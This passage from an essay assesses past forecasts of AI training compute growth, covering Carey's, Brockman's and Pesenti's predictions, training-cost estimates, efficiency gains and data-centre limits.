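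Carey's bound differs because he wrote at about the time of the break and claimed only that the trend could not outlast certain dates. He was right, but he and Brockman disagreed less than it seems. In the footnote where he called Brockman's forecast bold, Carey expected private companies to fall behind the trend before the five years were up, and the US government to manage at most one more year, so his bound for government spending allowed for Brockman being right. They disagreed about whether the trend would end in 2022, 2023 or 2024, but it was probably ending as they wrote.

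Pesenti has the best claim to having forecast the rate correctly. He said tenfold growth was "not possible" and didn't place the slowdown in the distant future. The next record, GPT-3, came ten months later and used only twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

### The money did not run out

Carey expected the trend to end when a single experiment cost $20 billion, or $200 billion if a government paid. Growth slowed when the largest experiment, AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million by his estimate, one two-thousandth of the $20 billion limit. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost only $600,000.

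They count only electricity and the value the hardware loses during training as the cost of a training run. They estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and assumed that such hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips come out. Nvidia had introduced the chips roughly two years before OpenAI used them for GPT-4, so the hardware had already lost nearly half its value. Over the reported 90 to 100 days of training, it would have lost about another $35 million. Electricity brings the total close to the published estimate of $40 million.

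Such estimates are accurate only to within a factor of three to four for models trained on GPUs and a factor of five for those trained on Google's TPUs, such as AlphaGo Zero. Carey's $10 million also covered preliminary experiments. Neither the uncertainty nor the experiments bring the cost close to $20 billion.

Costs then kept rising. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training grew 2.4-fold a year since 2016 across 45 frontier models (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). Their estimates based on cloud rental prices were roughly twice as high but grew at a similar rate, 2.6-fold a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a faster rate of 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which is also the current figure on Epoch AI's dashboard.

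| Training run | Year | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | $600,000 | Hardware wear and electricity |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $50,000 | Epoch AI's database |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $2.1 million | Epoch AI's database |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $40 million | Hardware wear and electricity |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | $30 million | Hardware wear and electricity |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about $500 million | Epoch AI's rough figure |

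The GPT-2 and GPT-3 figures appear in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Only loose estimates exist for 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives hundreds of millions of dollars for this year's frontier models and $1 billion to $3 billion for those of late 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) presents a scenario that starts at about $1.5 billion in 2026 and reaches $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030.

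If costs grow 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, a single run will reach Carey's $20 billion in mid-2028. At 2.4-fold, it will take until late 2029. But $20 billion may not be the most a company can spend. Carey took the figure from Amazon's and Google's research budgets in 2017. By 2025, Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in a single year, according to Transformer.

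One of Carey's inputs has held up well. He assumed that a given amount of compute would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, a rate that would multiply it tenfold in just under six years.

Carey also acknowledged that the trend might end early if AI research turned out to be less economically useful than people expected. That is closer to a plausible cause than his main argument. In 2018 the largest companies could have paid for a run 100 times the size of AlphaGo Zero, but it isn't clear what they would have got for the money. Hernandez, who co-wrote OpenAI's analysis, told Koehler and colleagues in 2020 that people had been willing to scale up as long as the returns exceeded the costs. On this account, companies limited their spending to what a larger model seemed to be worth, which was well below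 what they could afford. Nobody has shown that this caused the break, though.

Brockman made roughly the opposite mistake from Carey. He considered what the technology allowed but said little about the cost. A training run 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's would have needed about $800 billion of the same kind of hardware to finish in the same time.

### Pesenti's ceiling

Five months after his successful forecast about growth, Pesenti made a much worse one about cost. He told Knight in a Wired interview that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year (*Is AI development about to hit wall*, 2019). An experiment at the time might cost seven figures, he said, but the cost would not reach nine or ten because "nobody can afford that". *Facebook VP*, in Becker's Hospital Review, includes the same remark with the words "it's not possible" added.

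Less than six years after Pesenti's forecast, Grok 4 cost about five times the $100 million at which nine figures begin. Whether an earlier run passed that threshold depends on the accounting. GPT-4 cost $40 million by one measure, but $800 million if the full price of the hardware is counted. Pesenti may have meant only the next two or three years, since a seven-figure experiment growing tenfold a year would reach nine figures in two. If so, he was right. But he said "nobody can afford that," which describes a limit, and companies have since exceeded it.

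He sounded more positive about scale in a later podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *Jerome Pesenti — Large Language Models, PyTorch, and Meta*, recorded after he had left the company. Scale was "working amazingly well", he said, and a year earlier he wouldn't have guessed that AI would progress so far. Meta had just switched on a computing cluster that he called "staggeringly expensive". The rising cost worried him, but he couldn't see how to avoid it, given how well the models worked. He still thought developers were wasteful and could do more with less.

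In the same interview, he said that AI for advertising and recommendations had justified his team's whole budget several times over. This may best explain why his ceiling was wrong. A company can afford to spend more when it expects to earn more, but in 2019 he had treated the amount it could afford as more or less fixed.

### Did efficiency take over from compute?

Lohn and Musser expected future progress to rest "far more on a shift towards efficiency" than on massive increases in compute. For almost three years after their paper, mostly the opposite happened. They also suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, which writes computer code, and they expected this kind of shift to continue. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months after the paper, and training it took nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Grok 4 used about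 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

The evidence since late 2024 supports the stall forecasters more than earlier evidence did. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute, thanks to the methods behind reasoning models. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. During much of that time, training compute for most leading models grew slowly.

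This also counts against Garfinkel's forecast that progress in AI itself would slow "pretty soon" once compute could no longer grow so fast. Compute growth did slow, but this index shows no sign that progress did. The evidence against his forecast is weaker because he assumed no major changes to the status quo, and reasoning models were arguably such a change.

The efficiency gains weren't free of compute, however. As Epoch AI pointed out, the new methods require a great deal of testing and experimentation.

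By a rough calculation, the share of combined growth that comes from algorithms rather than compute has risen from about 18% to about 41%. Efficiency matters much more than it did, but compute still contributes the larger part. The first figure uses Lohn and Musser's estimates for 2012 to 2018, when algorithms improved about 1.7-fold a year and compute grew 11.5-fold. The second uses more recent rates of threefold for algorithms and fivefold for compute. Both shares are calculated from logarithms because the two rates multiply. The comparison is loose because the older algorithmic rate comes from image recognition and the newer one mainly from language models.

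Efficiency gains have helped followers more clearly than leaders. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that in 2026 developers could spend single-digit millions of dollars to replicate a model that cost tens of millions in 2023. At the frontier, meanwhile, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs requires $3 billion to $5 billion of capital. Lohn and Musser warned that a few rich organisations might come to control the most advanced models, and recommended that governments encourage the owners to give outside researchers access. Their concern now looks justified, largely because compute kept growing so much.

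Lohn's comments to Transformer in 2025 fit his earlier view that good algorithms are scarce, but they give money a larger role. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," he said, explaining how xAI had built Grok 4 by spending heavily. He described companies as choosing between pre-training, post-training and running their models for users. This account is more flexible than the paper's three limits of cost, chip supply and parallelisation, and it also explains how pre-training could stall for a year and then resume.

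Those three limits don't explain the break around 2018, but chip supply did matter later, when OpenAI had too few GPUs to make GPT-5 much larger. Parallelisation proved less of an obstacle than Lohn and Musser feared. They cited doubts that developers could train a transformer on many more chips than they were already using, and gave the example of Megatron-Turing NLG, which used 4,480 GPUs. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs.

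They did not present their most accurate number as a forecast. Using equations that OpenAI had published in 2020, they calculated that training a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about twice Epoch AI's later estimate for the real GPT-4. Their cost estimate of $200 million is five times the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues found. The higher compute accounts for roughly a factor of two, and their use of cloud prices explains most of the rest.

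The agreement on compute may be partly luck, because OpenAI has never confirmed how many parameters GPT-4 has. But the old trend line had passed a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, so a GPT-4 of this size would have been below it whenever it came out. Lohn and Musser's projection lacked a date. With GPT-4's actual release date, it implies growth of about 5.5-fold a year from GPT-3, which would have been a good forecast of the slower rate.

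### Electricity after GPT-5

Riché forecast slower growth in the number of GPUs used for the best models, starting right after GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't published that number for GPT-5 or GPT-6, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast as he wrote it. If the forecast is judged by the best models' training compute instead, the clearest slowdown came earlier than he predicted, in the two and a half years after GPT-4.

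Riché's reason for expecting a pause has mixed support. Transformer attributes the pause partly to the time needed to build large data centres, which was half of his argument, and partly to cheaper ways of improving models, a factor outside his argument. He had supposed that a 2.5-gigawatt site might take four years to build, but Epoch AI now finds that developers can build sites of about one gigawatt in about two years. If the larger site also took two years, a tenfold increase in GPUs would mean growth of 3.2-fold a year instead of his 1.8-fold. That is slightly faster than the 2.8-fold growth he estimated for investment before ChatGPT, but far below the tenfold growth he guessed for the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

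Riché cut his probability of a slowdown from 33% to 15% because companies could train one model across several sites, which may have been an overcorrection. The best evidence he found was a Google demonstration with more than 50,000 chips, a fiftieth of the number he expected GPT-6 to need. In late 2025, Transformer still described training across several sites as less efficient, and reported that xAI's Colossus was thought to be the only site large enough for a 10^27 FLOP run. The cut improves his Brier score from 0.11 to 0.02 if the slowdown did not happen, but worsens it from 0.45 to 0.72 if it did.

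He deserves credit for another prediction, made in April 2024, that investment would also go into "scaling at inference time", meaning more computation while a model works on an answer. Five months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which do this.

### Was the slowdown too obvious to earn credit?

One could argue that predicting the end of tenfold annual growth takes no skill, because nothing can grow that fast for long. Lohn and Musser's calculation supports this argument, since a single model would have cost more than US GDP by 2026 on the old trend. A forecaster who said only that the trend would end some day should get no credit.

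But well-placed people were forecasting that the trend would continue. Brockman, the chief technology officer of the organisation that had measured it, told Congress that it would last another five years. He repeated the phone-battery comparison in 2019, at the same VentureBeat conference where Pesenti said that companies could not keep up with tenfold growth. The end of the trend was not obvious even afterwards, since in 2022 two careful researchers could still describe it as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. Forecasts that named a near date, or said that growth was about to slow, therefore deserve some credit, though less than if they had predicted the slower rate.

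Another objection is that the stall forecasters predicted the end of a single trend that never existed. Sevilla and colleagues thought OpenAI's trend line joined ordinary models to a few exceptional Go programs. If they were right, the line was a statistical artifact. For notable models as a whole, a straight line since 2010 fits about as well as any line with a break.

If that is right, there was no slowdown to explain, but this doesn't change how the forecasts about future growth turned out. If Brockman and Pesenti had bet in July 2019 on whether the largest runs would keep growing tenfold a year, Pesenti would have won whether growth fell from 11.5-fold or had never really been that high. In the second case, Brockman would have extrapolated from a rate that never existed.

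### What the lower rate changes

Compute that grows 11.5-fold a year increases by a factor of about 3 × 10^8 over eight years. At 4.5-fold a year, near the middle of the later estimates, it increases by a factor of about 1.7 × 10^5, which is 1,800 times less. Lohn and Musser's trend line stood at about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP when OpenAI published its analysis in May 2018. After eight years of growth from that point, a training run at Grok 4's cost per operation would cost nearly $4 trillion at the faster rate and about $2 billion at the slower rate.

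The difference also affects when training runs reach a given scale. In 2018 Carey estimated how much compute simulating a human brain for 18 years would take, as a very rough guide to what human-level AI might need. His median was 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10^26 FLOP, though estimates of the brain's computing power vary so widely that the true figure could be many thousands of times lower or higher. On the old trend, the largest run would have reached that median around the start of 2022. Grok 4 came close to it in July 2025. If growth had fallen back to the pace of Moore's law after AlphaGo Zero, as Carey thought might happen once the money ran out, the largest run would have reached it only in the early 2040s.
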